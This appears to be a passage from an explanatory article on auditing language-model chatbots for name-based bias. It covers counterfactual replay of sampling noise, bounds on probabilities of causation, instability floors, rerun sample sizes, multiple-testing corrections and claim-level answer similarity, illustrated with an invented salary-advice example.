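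Changing the name on file from "Laura" to "Thomas" makes "negotiate" more likely. A user called Laura who received "negotiate" would therefore have received it under the other name too. Only users who received "accept" could have received a different answer.

Stability fully determines the counterfactual when there are only two options. With more options, samplers that produce the same probabilities can give different counterfactuals for the same case. The probabilities below come from an example by Oberst and Sontag, but the advice is invented.

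| Advice | With "Laura" | With "Thomas" |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.25 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accept | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Ask for time | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose Laura received "negotiate". Inverse transform sampling, a standard alternative to Gumbel-max, lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and outputs the one on which a random number falls. With the options in the table's order, Laura's number was between 0.25 and 0.5. The same number gives "accept" when the name on file is "Thomas". If the programmer had swapped the last two options, the result for "Thomas" would have been "ask for time". Gumbel-max sampling keeps "negotiate" with probability 0.77 and otherwise switches to "ask for time".

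The first of these results is strange because "accept" replaces "negotiate" even though "accept" has become less likely and "negotiate" has not. Stability rules this out, but many samplers besides Gumbel-max satisfy stability, so choosing Gumbel-max needs further justification. Ravfogel and colleagues base their choice on a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. They show that, with more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this process match a language model's probabilities. They acknowledge that adopting Thurstone's model is an appeal to precedent.

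### The first experiments

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The Llama model wrote a short story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its gold and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed close for several sentences before diverging to an ending in which Maeve is reunited with her lost love. Because the noise was the same, only the name change can account for the happier ending.

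They then took the answers to 2,000 real chat prompts and replaced a single token in each, once in the first half and, in a separate test, once in the second half. Each time, they regenerated everything after the replaced token. For both models and at every setting tested, replayed text was closer to the original than text generated with fresh noise. This was true even at the common settings that restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens. Those settings remove the guarantee of stability, because changing the prompt can push a token out of the permitted set. Replay with inverse transform sampling also produced text closer to the original than a fresh run did, but not as close as replay with Gumbel-max.

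In their last experiment, on bias, they had each model invent census records, which yielded 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. Each record listed the person's sex before marital status, number of children, occupation and income. To measure the direct effect of sex on income, they changed the sex, kept every other entry before income, and regenerated the income with the original noise. To measure the total effect, they regenerated everything after the entry for sex, so changing a woman to a man could also change the occupation.

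In the Llama records, most men would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income had they been men. This held for both effects, which Chatzi and colleagues call moderate, though the total effect varied more from person to person. Men and women had identical median incomes in the original records, so comparing medians would have missed the bias. When the researchers changed the race of Asian American people in the Ministral records to Black or African American, those people's occupations shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities.

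This is good evidence that replay can reveal effects that group medians hide, but it differs considerably from an audit of advice to a user, because the people were fictional and their sex was a word in the model's own output. The order of the entries also limited what the total effect could include. For instance, education came after income, so none of the effect could pass through it. Replay itself may also have caused some of the extra variation in the total effect, because if a new occupation takes up more tokens than the old one, all the later noise is applied to different words.

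### Recovering noise that nobody stored

Chatzi's method works for answers generated with logging switched on, but Laura's chatbot probably kept no such log. Ravfogel and colleagues instead start from the text alone and work backwards to noise that could have produced it, a procedure they call hindsight Gumbel sampling.

The auditor first runs the model over the recorded prompt and answer to get the probability of every token at each step. The token that appeared must have had the highest score, so the auditor draws its score at random from the distribution of highest scores. The auditor then draws a score for each of the other tokens, rejecting any value above that score. Subtracting each token's log-probability from its score leaves the noise. Rerunning the model with this noise and "Thomas" on file gives one possible counterfactual answer.

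Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the auditor repeats the procedure. Laura's "accept" would change to "negotiate" in about one in six repetitions. The auditor therefore gets only a probability that her response would have changed, unless a stored generator state is available to determine whether it would have.

In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues mostly changed the model rather than the prompt. In one, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and many changed in other ways too. One sentence originally dated the museum to 1308 and credited a Bernard le Gendre, but its counterfactual dated it to 1108 and credited Pope Hadrian. The method applies equally to a changed prompt, and auditors may likewise find that a narrow change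 alters parts of a text that seem unrelated to it.

The recovered noise is only as good as the model used to recover it. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to student essays, using a language model as a stand-in for the process that produced them. They wanted to improve the essays while keeping them close to the originals, and teachers judged the results more similar to the students' work than the results of other methods. Noise recovered this way is useful for editing, but it isn't a record of the student's thinking. An auditor who used a different, open model to analyse a commercial chatbot's answer would have the same problem.

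McNichols and colleagues also multiply the noise by an adjustable factor, with larger values keeping the new text closer to the old. Mathematically, this acts like changing the temperature. The change is harmless when the aim is to give a student a helpful example, but an auditor has to leave the factor at 1. Otherwise, the replay comes from a model with different settings from the one Laura used.

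### How far the probabilities leave the answer open

If an auditor replays Laura's response with Gumbel noise under the name Thomas, there is a one in six chance that "accept" becomes "negotiate". This chance depends on the coupling. The table compares three couplings, all of which produce "accept" with probability 0.6 for Laura and 0.5 for Thomas.

| | Shared Gumbel noise | Independent draws | Reversed rule |
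|---|---|---|---|
| "Accept" under both names | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Accept" for Laura, "negotiate" for Thomas | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Negotiate" for Laura, "accept" for Thomas | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Negotiate" under both names | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Chance that the answer flips** | **0.10** | **0.50** | **0.90** |
| **Chance of a flip, given "accept" for Laura** | **1/6** | **1/2** | **5/6** |

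The last row is the second row divided by 0.6, the probability that Laura receives "accept". The reversed rule is contrived, but it fits all the data that reruns can provide.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such data can establish. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. Write $p$ for the probability of "accept" with "Laura" on file and $q$ for its probability with "Thomas". When the auditor sets the name, so that nothing else can influence both the name and the answer, their result is

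$$\frac{\max(0,\;p-q)}{p} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\;1-q)}{p}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the bounds are 0.1/0.6 and 0.5/0.6, or 1/6 and 5/6. These bounds are as tight as the data allow, because for any value between them, some causal model fits the same probabilities. More reruns would estimate the two probabilities more precisely but would not bring the bounds closer together.

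Only further knowledge about how the answer arises can tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) states the general principle that restricting the set of possible counterfactual distributions tightens them. One such restriction is monotonicity, the assumption that replacing "Laura" with "Thomas" never turns "negotiate" into "accept". This assumption sets the third row of the table to zero and fixes the probability at the lower limit. Oberst and Sontag proved that stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes, which is why shared Gumbel noise gives exactly 1/6.

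The gap between the limits also shrinks when the model's output is nearly certain under one of the names. At temperature 0.1, Laura receives "accept" with probability 0.98 and Thomas still receives it with probability 0.5, so the probability of necessity is between 0.49 and 0.51. A wide range can still support a firm conclusion if all of it lies above one half. Tian and Pearl show that this happens whenever the outcome is more than twice as likely with the supposed cause as without it, a threshold courts have often used. In Laura's original example, the outcome is only 1.2 times as likely.

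### The case for a plain rerun

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that a plain rerun, shown in the middle column of the table, already gives the counterfactual. A language model's designers intend its sampling to be random. If we take that seriously, what the sampler did with one prompt carries no information about what it would have done with another, and the probability of a counterfactual answer is just its ordinary probability under the new prompt. Laura's chance of having received "negotiate" is then 1/2. Anyone who can use the chatbot can estimate this probability, even for commercial models whose samplers they can't access.

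Beckers regards counterfactual stability as an optional bias towards answers close to the original. The bias suits only some purposes. For example, someone looking for a small change to the prompt that would produce a very different answer has no reason to favour answers that stay the same. Gumbel-max also does more than stability requires. In an example Beckers takes from earlier work, two outcomes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under the new prompt. Stability permits both outcomes, but Gumbel-max shifts their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65.

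Using plain reruns in a discrimination audit counts random variation as an effect of the name. Suppose that the name has no influence, so that "accept" has probability 0.6 whichever name is on file. On Beckers's account, an "accept" for Laura would still have had a 40% chance of being "negotiate" for Thomas. In another of Beckers's examples, with a thousand equally likely answers, the chance of a different answer would be 99.9%. An auditor would have to compare every such figure with the instability floor before attributing any of it to the name. With shared noise, the chance of a different answer is zero in both cases, which is correct for a model that ignores names.

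Beckers offers a way to add stability without Gumbel noise, by excluding the answers that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In Laura's case, an "accept" then has an even chance of changing and a "negotiate" always stays the same. But averaged over many users called Laura, the counterfactual answer is "accept" only 30% of the time, while the model with "Thomas" on file outputs it 50% of the time. This mismatch is a good reason to prefer a coupling for an audit, because a coupling by construction reproduces the model's real output probabilities under both names.

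### Tokens and meanings

These calculations all assume that the advice depends on a single token. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that replaying noise token by token preserves wording when it should preserve meaning. In the paper's example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the model more likely to choose "2" again, so its caution with the bear leads to a prediction that it would be reckless with the lion.

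This objection matters little for numbered options, which keep their meanings if only the name on file changes. It matters more for long free-text answers. "You should take it" and "Accepting makes sense" give Laura the same advice in different tokens. Once a replayed answer starts with a different word, the noise at each later position is applied to a different sentence. By the recommendation, the replay may be little better than a fresh draw, and the chance of a flip could rise from 1/6 towards 1/2, which would overstate the effect of the name.

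Pona and colleagues add a variable that stands for the meaning of the output, such as whether an action is cautious. They infer the noise behind the observed meaning, work out the counterfactual meaning, and then favour texts that express it. In one test, GPT2-XL completed 250 biographies, and they altered the model's internal representations to make male biographies resemble female ones. The most probable profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method. In a test that changed one token in the prompt and tracked emotions, the figures for the same model were 32% and 2%.

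A method scores better on these measures if it keeps the meaning the same, which this one is designed to do. But a low figure isn't automatically better in a fairness audit, because a profession that changes along with gender could be the bias the auditor is looking for. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals average out to the model's ordinary probabilities under the new conditions. The method therefore can't hide a shift in the overall odds, although it does affect whose answers appear to have changed.

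For Laura, the natural choice of meaning is the recommendation itself. An auditor could classify each answer as "accept" or "negotiate" and apply a coupling to those two categories, which makes the arithmetic as simple as in the table. This requires defining the categories and generating enough answers to estimate their probabilities. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends Gumbel-max replay to agents, which act as well as talk, so it must also model how the environment responds to each action.

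### What an auditor needs to see

Every method requires the model version, the sampling settings, and the exact text that went into the model, including hidden instructions and stored facts about the user. The methods differ in what else they require and in how definite an answer they give.

| What the auditor has | Method | Result for Laura's "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers under both names | Tian and Pearl's bounds | Between 1/6 and 5/6 |
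| The same, and the assumption that the two draws are unrelated | Plain rerun | 1/2 |
| The probability of every token, and a Gumbel-max sampler | Hindsight sampling | 1/6 |
| The weights, the sampler's code and the stored generator state | Exact replay | Yes or no |

A user of a hosted chatbot typically sees only the text of the answer. The company keeps the weights, full token probabilities, hidden instructions and sampler details private, and may never have saved the generator state. An outside auditor can rerun the message and compute bounds, but must assume that the service is still running the same model with the same settings. Pona's method also needs only sampled answers, so it is one of the few ways an outside auditor can learn more than the bounds, but it requires more assumptions.

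The company could do much better by storing generator states, which take up hardly any space. Replaying an answer takes no more computation than generating another one. To check that a replay works, the auditor can run it with "Laura" still on file, which should reproduce her original answer word for word. If it doesn't, something other than the name has changed, and the replay under "Thomas" can't show what the model would have said.

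### Built-in and assumed couplings

Gumbel noise may be a fact about the software as well as an assumption made by the auditor. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that PyTorch's default sampler already uses the Gumbel-max method, and uses this to compare models. Giving two models the same random seed changes which outputs are paired without changing either model's probabilities, and it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

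If Laura's chatbot ran on such a sampler, then "the same noise with another name" would describe something the program could have done. The 1/6 would follow from its code, and an auditor with the stored generator state could replace it with a yes or no that another auditor could check. If the coupling is only assumed, two auditors who assume different couplings can reach different conclusions about Laura, and no experiment on the model's outputs will show which of them is right.

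Beckers objects to this kind of literalism. Computers produce random numbers from ordinary details, such as the time at which a program runs. On a literal reading, Laura's counterfactual answer could therefore depend on whether she wrote on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, which has nothing to do with the model or her name. But everyday counterfactuals depend on such accidents too. Even if a driver would have avoided a collision by leaving home a minute later, it still makes sense to ask whether working brakes would have prevented it, given the time the driver actually left.

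A built-in coupling is therefore the better choice for judging whether this particular answer would have been different. It is a poor measure of how biased a service is, because it depends on engineering choices that don't change the probability of any answer. Suppose a company derives its random seed from the full text of the prompt. Changing the name then also changes the noise, and the chance that Laura's "accept" would have been "negotiate" rises from 1/6 to about 1/2. A rival using the same model with a seed that doesn't depend on the prompt would appear far less biased, although both services recommend accepting to Laura with probability 0.6 and to Thomas with probability 0.5.

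## How can an effect of the attribute be told from chance?

Without a stored generator state to replay, an auditor can only resend Laura's message under each name and compare the answers. Some answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the name. With "Laura" on file, the model outputs "accept" with probability 0.6, so two runs of her unchanged message disagree 48% of the time. This rate is the message's instability floor, and the auditor needs it to interpret the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the name changes.

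In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the floor for a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient from triage to follow-up. They ran each of 16 fictional cases ten times without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions in each run. Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers to compare for each decision in a case. Across all cases and decisions, 374 of the 4,320 pairs (8.7%) disagreed.

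The rate varied widely between decisions. Pairs of runs disagreed 2.2% of the time about sending the patient to intensive care, and 17.9% of the time about urging caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so some of that disagreement may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the whole floor came from the other 21, which were borderline. Across six models the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the models at the two extremes were almost the same size, with 4 and 3.8 billion parameters. A floor measured on another model, or on another decision by the same model, is therefore a poor substitute.

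### Can the auditor remove the noise?

At temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this on four models running on their own computer, disagreement between repeated runs fell to zero for three models and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. Repeated runs of a model on a commercial service still disagreed in 2.3% of pairs. The token probabilities themselves can shift slightly, because a server processes requests in batches and the order of its arithmetic depends on what else is in the batch. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews could not distinguish one model's flip rate of 0.5% from this kind of noise, and they had measured the noise and the flip rate on different hosting services.

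A test at temperature 0 would also give misleading results for a chatbot that normally samples its answers. Changing the name would always flip the answer if it lowered the probability of "accept" from 0.51 to 0.49, but never if it lowered it from 0.95 to 0.55.

Majority voting has the same drawback. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor (confidence interval 18% to 64%). In Laura's case, the majority of five runs would be "accept" with probability 0.68 under her name and 0.5 under Thomas's. Voting would therefore widen the gap from 10 percentage points to 18, although the chatbot's users don't get advice by majority vote.

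### What a flip rate measures

Write $p$ for the probability of "accept" with "Laura" on file and $q$ for its probability with "Thomas". Two runs under Laura's name disagree if one gives "accept" and the other "negotiate", in either order, so her floor is $2p(1-p) = 0.48$. Thomas's is $2q(1-q) = 0.50$. One independent run under each name disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, and Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

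$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

Multiplying out both sides confirms this. The left side is $p + q - 2pq$. The mean of the two floors is $p + q - p^2 - q^2$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $p^2 - 2pq + q^2$, which is the squared difference. With Laura's numbers, the flip rate is $0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50$.

A shift of 10 percentage points in the advice thus adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate no higher than the floor doesn't prove that a model is fair. The right baseline is the mean of both names' floors, because a comparison with only one of them can hide the effect. Laura's answer and Thomas's disagree half the time, but so do two answers to Thomas, and an auditor who had measured only Thomas's floor would find no excess. The excess over a single floor can even be negative. If the change of name had raised the probability of "accept"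 from 0.6 to 0.7, the flip rate would be 0.46, which is below Laura's own floor of 0.48.

A single flipped pair, such as two screenshots with different advice, is weak evidence of an effect. Suppose the auditor takes Laura's "accept", runs her message once with "Thomas" on file, and gets "negotiate". That result occurs 50% of the time if the name has the effect assumed here and 40% of the time if it has none. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now consider the effect 56% likely.

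In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, and 6 of 24 decisions differed from those in the reference runs. Sending the reference description again, character for character, changed 5. Without the second figure, the first could easily have passed for a finding. (They later noticed that they had reworded one prompt in the reference runs, so even the 5 isn't a clean floor.)

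### How many reruns one message needs

Comparing the two probabilities directly works much better than counting flips. The standard formula for the number of runs under each name is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the name has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the assumed size if it exists. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives about 385 runs under each name, or 770 in all.

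| Probability of "accept" for Thomas | Gap from Laura's 0.6 | Runs needed under each name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 points | 1,531 |
| 0.50 | 10 points | 385 |
| 0.40 | 20 points | 95 |
| 0.30 | 30 points | 40 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many samples. Detecting Laura's gap through the flip rate instead would take nearly 20,000 independent pairs, even if the auditor already knew both floors exactly. It would take so many because the flip rate doesn't record the direction of each change.

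A test with 385 runs under each name doesn't measure the gap precisely either. If the observed gap were 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3 to 17 points. That is enough to conclude that the name changed Laura's odds, but not to tell whether the change was trivial or serious. The test also doesn't show whether her own answer would have been different, which still depends on the coupling.

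Sometimes the auditor can avoid sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that when an answer must be one of two tokens, an auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can compute the difference exactly. If Laura's advice were a single token, reading two probabilities would replace 770 runs. This doesn't work for a page of prose, because the probability of "accept" is spread over an enormous number of possible texts.

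The order of the runs matters too, since companies update hosted models without notice. If an auditor ran all of Laura's messages on Monday and all of Thomas's on Tuesday, a change caused by an overnight update would look like an effect of the name. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the two conditions in random order and recording the time of every run.

### Testing many messages at once

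An auditor who wants to know about the service, and not about Laura in particular, can use messages from many users and run each message once under each name. McNemar's test suits this design. The auditor sets aside the messages on which the two answers agree and counts how many disagreements go in each direction. If the name has no effect, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other. Out of 25 disagreements, a split of 18 to 7 gives a p-value of 0.043, and a split of 17 to 8 gives 0.11. No result can be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, and six are enough only if they all go the same way.

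The test doesn't require a separate estimate of the floor, because sampling noise adds disagreements equally in both directions. The floor still affects how many cases the study needs. At 8.7%, an auditor needs about 289 cases to expect 25 disagreements if the attribute has no effect.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 2,000 audits of several kinds to see what the test would detect. When a change of description raised the probability of a decision by 10 percentage points in every case, the test found an effect in 44% of audits with 100 cases and 94% of audits with 300. When the change raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test found an effect in only 5.2% of audits with 300 cases. An auditor who got a null result could not tell from it that the description had affected every case.

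The average flip rate was almost the same in both simulations, at about 12%, because it depends on the square of each effect, and squaring removes the sign. Squaring makes flip rates insensitive to small effects, but it also stops opposite effects from cancelling. An auditor who repeats every case under both names can subtract the mean floor from the flip rate to estimate the average squared effect. This estimate is useful where opposite effects are plausible, but it would need a great many runs, since the difference in these simulations was only between 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points.

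### What shared noise saves

The auditor can also reduce the noise by using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair, so that much of the random variation cancels out. This is a standard simulation technique called common random numbers (Mahale, 2026, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*).

For comparisons between models on benchmark questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues worked out that sharing the noise lowers the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance. With independent noise, the variance for Laura and Thomas would be $0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49$. With shared Gumbel noise, the two answers differ only 10% of the time, always in the same direction, so the variance falls to $0.10 - 0.01 = 0.09$. With 0.09 in place of 0.49, the sample size formula gives about 71 runs under each name instead of 385.

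In one experiment comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction was larger for models that were more alike and disappeared for very different models. None of the experiments compared one model's responses under two different names on file. The algebra still applies to that case, and two such runs should be more alike than runs of two separate models. But long answers will lose much of the benefit once their wording diverges.

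When an answer is one token long, a single flip under shared noise proves that the name changed the probabilities, but not by how much. In Laura's case, the auditor has an 81% chance of seeing at least one flip in 16 pairs.

The absence of a flip proves much less than a flip does. Mahale built an artificial four-step agent in which an early step influenced the outcome both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the two influences cancelled, so the measured effect under shared noise was exactly zero even though the step's direct effect was 0.25.

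This reasoning requires a server that reproduces its calculations exactly, and according to Mahale, batching limits this. Some services also ignore the seed, the number that fixes the random draws. Young and Matthews found that one of their models ran on a service that didn't accept a seed and another on a service that didn't honour it, so pairing on the seed didn't help for those two models.

Two mistakes are easy to make with shared noise:

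- Comparing a flip rate under shared noise with an ordinary floor makes almost any model look fair. Laura's flip rate would be 10% against a floor of about 49%. Young and Matthews avoided this by also counting flips between runs with different seeds.
- Giving every case the same seed makes the cases depend on each other. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that a seed shared across multiple-choice questions moved all of Qwen2.5-7B's answers towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between passes by nearly 12 times as much as they would have with unrelated answers. McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so the auditor should share noise within a pair and draw new noise for the next message.

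### Judging one employer from a few applications

No human employer would sit through 770 nearly identical applications. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, studied how much a handful can reveal about a single job. They reanalysed résumé experiments, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, which had sent four applications to each job. Four applications settle little by themselves. But the results from all the jobs together show how common discrimination is and how severe, and Bayes' rule combines this with the record of each one:

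$$P(\text{discriminates} \mid \text{callbacks}) = \frac{P(\text{callbacks} \mid \text{discriminates}) \; P(\text{discriminates})}{P(\text{callbacks})}$$

If no employer discriminated, even the most suspicious callback record would be due to chance. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 13% of jobs involved discrimination against Black applicants. Among jobs that called back both White applicants and neither Black one, the share was at least 72%. Discrimination was slight at most jobs and heavy at a few, a pattern that the average callback gap of about three percentage points could not have revealed.

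These posterior probabilities depend on assumptions about the other employers. In a later experiment with 2,305 jobs for recent graduates, the same record of two White callbacks and no Black ones gave a posterior of at least 85%. A simpler model with two types of employer, which put the overall share of discriminators at 17%, gave 62%. Both figures are high enough to justify suspicion, but only the first would lead to an investigation if the threshold were 80%.

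Kline and Walters used the two-type model to calculate the error rates of a larger test. With five applications from each group and a threshold of 80%, a regulator would detect about 7.5% of discriminating jobs and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 10,000 jobs, 1,700 would be discriminating, and the test would flag about 128 of them and at most 17 others. Nearly nine in ten flags would be correct, but the test would miss most discriminating jobs. A regulator who distrusted the model and wanted to guard against the worst case would raise the threshold only to 83%.

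A conventional significance test does badly by comparison. With four applications per job, testing at the 1% level is equivalent to investigating every employer whose posterior probability of discriminating exceeds 33%. Kline and Walters conclude that most of those investigations would be mistaken.

Kline and Walters's method can be applied to language models with each user's message in place of a job. The auditor would first estimate, from many messages, how often a name shifts the advice and by how much, then update that estimate with reruns of Laura's message. Reruns with fresh noise are independent, whereas Kline and Walters had to check that callbacks behaved like independent trials and doubted that they would with many more applications. The method's weakness is that its result depends on which messages the auditor uses for comparison. If names rarely matter in routine questions and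 Laura's question is unusual, an initial estimate based on routine questions will make the auditor too sceptical of her complaint.

Their definition of discrimination also matches only one of the two targets of an individual audit. By that definition, an employer discriminates if its callback probabilities differ by race, even if it has not yet treated any applicant differently. For Laura, the corresponding posterior would be about her odds, not the answer she read.

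### False alarms in large screenings

Suppose a company screens 10,000 responses, and the name shifted the advice by 10 points in 100 of them but had no effect in the rest. With 385 runs under each name for every message, the company would detect 80 of the 100. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 14% of the 575 flagged responses would be real cases.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05 \times k/10{,}000$, and flags every case up to that rank. For independent tests, this keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases, at or below 5%. That share is closely related to Kline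 and Walters's posterior. If 5% of the employers with a given record are innocent, the posterior for that record is 95%.

The table shows approximately what each rule would require if the company still wanted to find 80 of the 100 real cases.

| Rule | Runs under each name, per message | False alarms expected | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for every test | 385 | 495 | 7.7 million |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 940 | 4 | 19 million |
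| Bonferroni at 5% | 1,430 | 0.05 | 29 million |

Making the significance threshold 10,000 times stricter requires less than four times as many runs, because evidence against a false null hypothesis builds up quickly. Someone studying employers could never get that much more data about each one.

Screening in two rounds takes even fewer runs. The company could test every message with 385 runs under each name and then retest only the 575 flagged messages with 1,430 new runs under each name, for a total of about 9.3 million runs. With a Bonferroni correction for the 575 tests in the second round, it would still find about 74 of the 100 real cases and expect almost no false alarms.

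The second round has to use new runs because noise exaggerated the gap on some of the flagged messages. With 385 runs under each name, an observed gap must be at least about 7 points to be significant. A message with a true gap of 3 points is therefore flagged only when its estimate is more than double the true value, and reporting that first-round estimate would overstate the harm to the user who sent the message.

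The same problem arises when auditing a single response if the auditor tries several comparisons. Testing "Laura" against ten different men's names at the 5% level gives up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To avoid this, the auditor has to choose the comparison name before seeing any answers, or correct for every name tried, including those that showed no significant difference.

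## When do two differently worded answers differ in substance?

An auditor counting how often a chatbot tells Laura to accept has to read each answer and decide what it recommends. Two runs of the same message almost never produce identical text, so a rule that counted every change of wording would report a flip nearly every time. A rule that is too loose would miss advice that costs one user money.

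Suppose Laura asks what salary to request, and the auditor gets these two invented answers:

| With "Laura" on file | With "Thomas" on file |
|---|---|
| Ask for $92,000. | Request $98,000. |
| Mention your certification. | Point to your certification. |
| Get the offer in writing first. | Have them put the offer in writing before you reply. |
| Ask about working from home. | Ask for a signing bonus. |

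The answers agree on two points and differ on two others, and one of the differences amounts to $6,000. Whether an audit would detect these differences depends on what it measures.

### Overall similarity

The simplest rule compares the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists align, with 1 for a perfect match. In CAFFE, the testing framework built by Parziale and colleagues, the tester chooses a similarity measure and a threshold, and a pair of answers fails if its similarity falls below the threshold.

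Their worked example uses a threshold of 0.7, but their study uses 0.9. They chose 0.9 because a stricter threshold catches more differences, and because fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equity. Neither reason is convincing. A threshold of 1 would catch even more differences, including every harmless rewording. And a gap of 0.1 in a measure such as loan approval rates has no fixed relation to a drop of 0.1 in cosine similarity.

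Parziale and colleagues report that CAFFE improved the detection of unfair answers by up to 60% over an earlier testing method. They acknowledge that there is no universal standard for labelling an answer fair or unfair, so some of the extra detections may be false alarms. Some of their prompts are about the group itself. One pair, for example, is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and good answers to the two prompts should differ.

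The salary answers pose the opposite risk. Both texts cover the same subject and share most of their content, so changing one figure would probably barely affect their similarity score. A chatty answer and a terse one could easily get a lower similarity score even though they recommend the same salary.

### Comparing claims

A finer method is FiSCo, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, developed for long answers. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and checks every claim against the other answer. The other answer may support the claim (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Of all the claims in the two answers, let $e$ be the share that the other answer supports, $n$ the share on which it is neutral and $c$ the share that it contradicts. The similarity of the two answers is a weighted sum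 of these shares, with weights between 0 and 1:

$$S = \alpha e + \beta n + \gamma c$$

Xu and colleagues start with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set to zero, so $S$ is the share of claims that the other answer supports. The two salary answers contain eight claims in total. Each answer supports the other's advice about the certification and the written offer, so four claims are supported. The two salary figures contradict each other, and the last two suggestions have no counterpart. The similarity is therefore 4/8, or 0.5.

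That number means little until the auditor knows how similar two answers to Laura would be. Suppose the auditor runs the message again under each name. Laura's new answer replaces working from home with a training budget, and Thomas's replaces the signing bonus with working from home. Everything else stays the same.

| Pair of answers | Supported claims | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Laura's first and second | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
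| Thomas's first and second | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Laura's first, Thomas's first | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Laura's first, Thomas's second | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Laura's second, Thomas's first | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Laura's second, Thomas's second | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

The average similarity is 0.75 among answers for each name and 0.56 between answers for different names, so changing the name appears to lower similarity by 0.19. If Laura's two answers had also scored 0.5, the original comparison would not have been evidence of an effect.

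Four answers are too few to rule out chance. FiSCo uses Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter around them. Ten answers per group give 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. The test assumes these 190 scores are independent, but they all come from the same 20 answers. A safer check is to shuffle the names among the 20 answers many times and count how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears.

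Xu and colleagues tested FiSCo's similarity score on 383 cases in which people had judged which of two long answers was closer in meaning to a third. The score matched the human judgment 80% of the time, the best embedding method 77%, and a simple comparison of word counts 61%. A second test measured how often each method correctly identified whether two sets of ten answers came from the same persona. FiSCo was correct 70% of the time, a measure of overlapping phrases 67%, and a toxicity score about 50%. FiSCo's result is modest, because the personas could be as different as a recent graduate and a middle-aged professional with over ten years of experience.

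When Xu and colleagues ran FiSCo on nine models, the share of prompts with a significant difference ranged from 5% for gender in Claude 3 Sonnet to 37% for race in Mistral 7B. A test at the 5% level would flag about 5% of prompts even if there were no bias, so the lowest figure is not evidence of bias.

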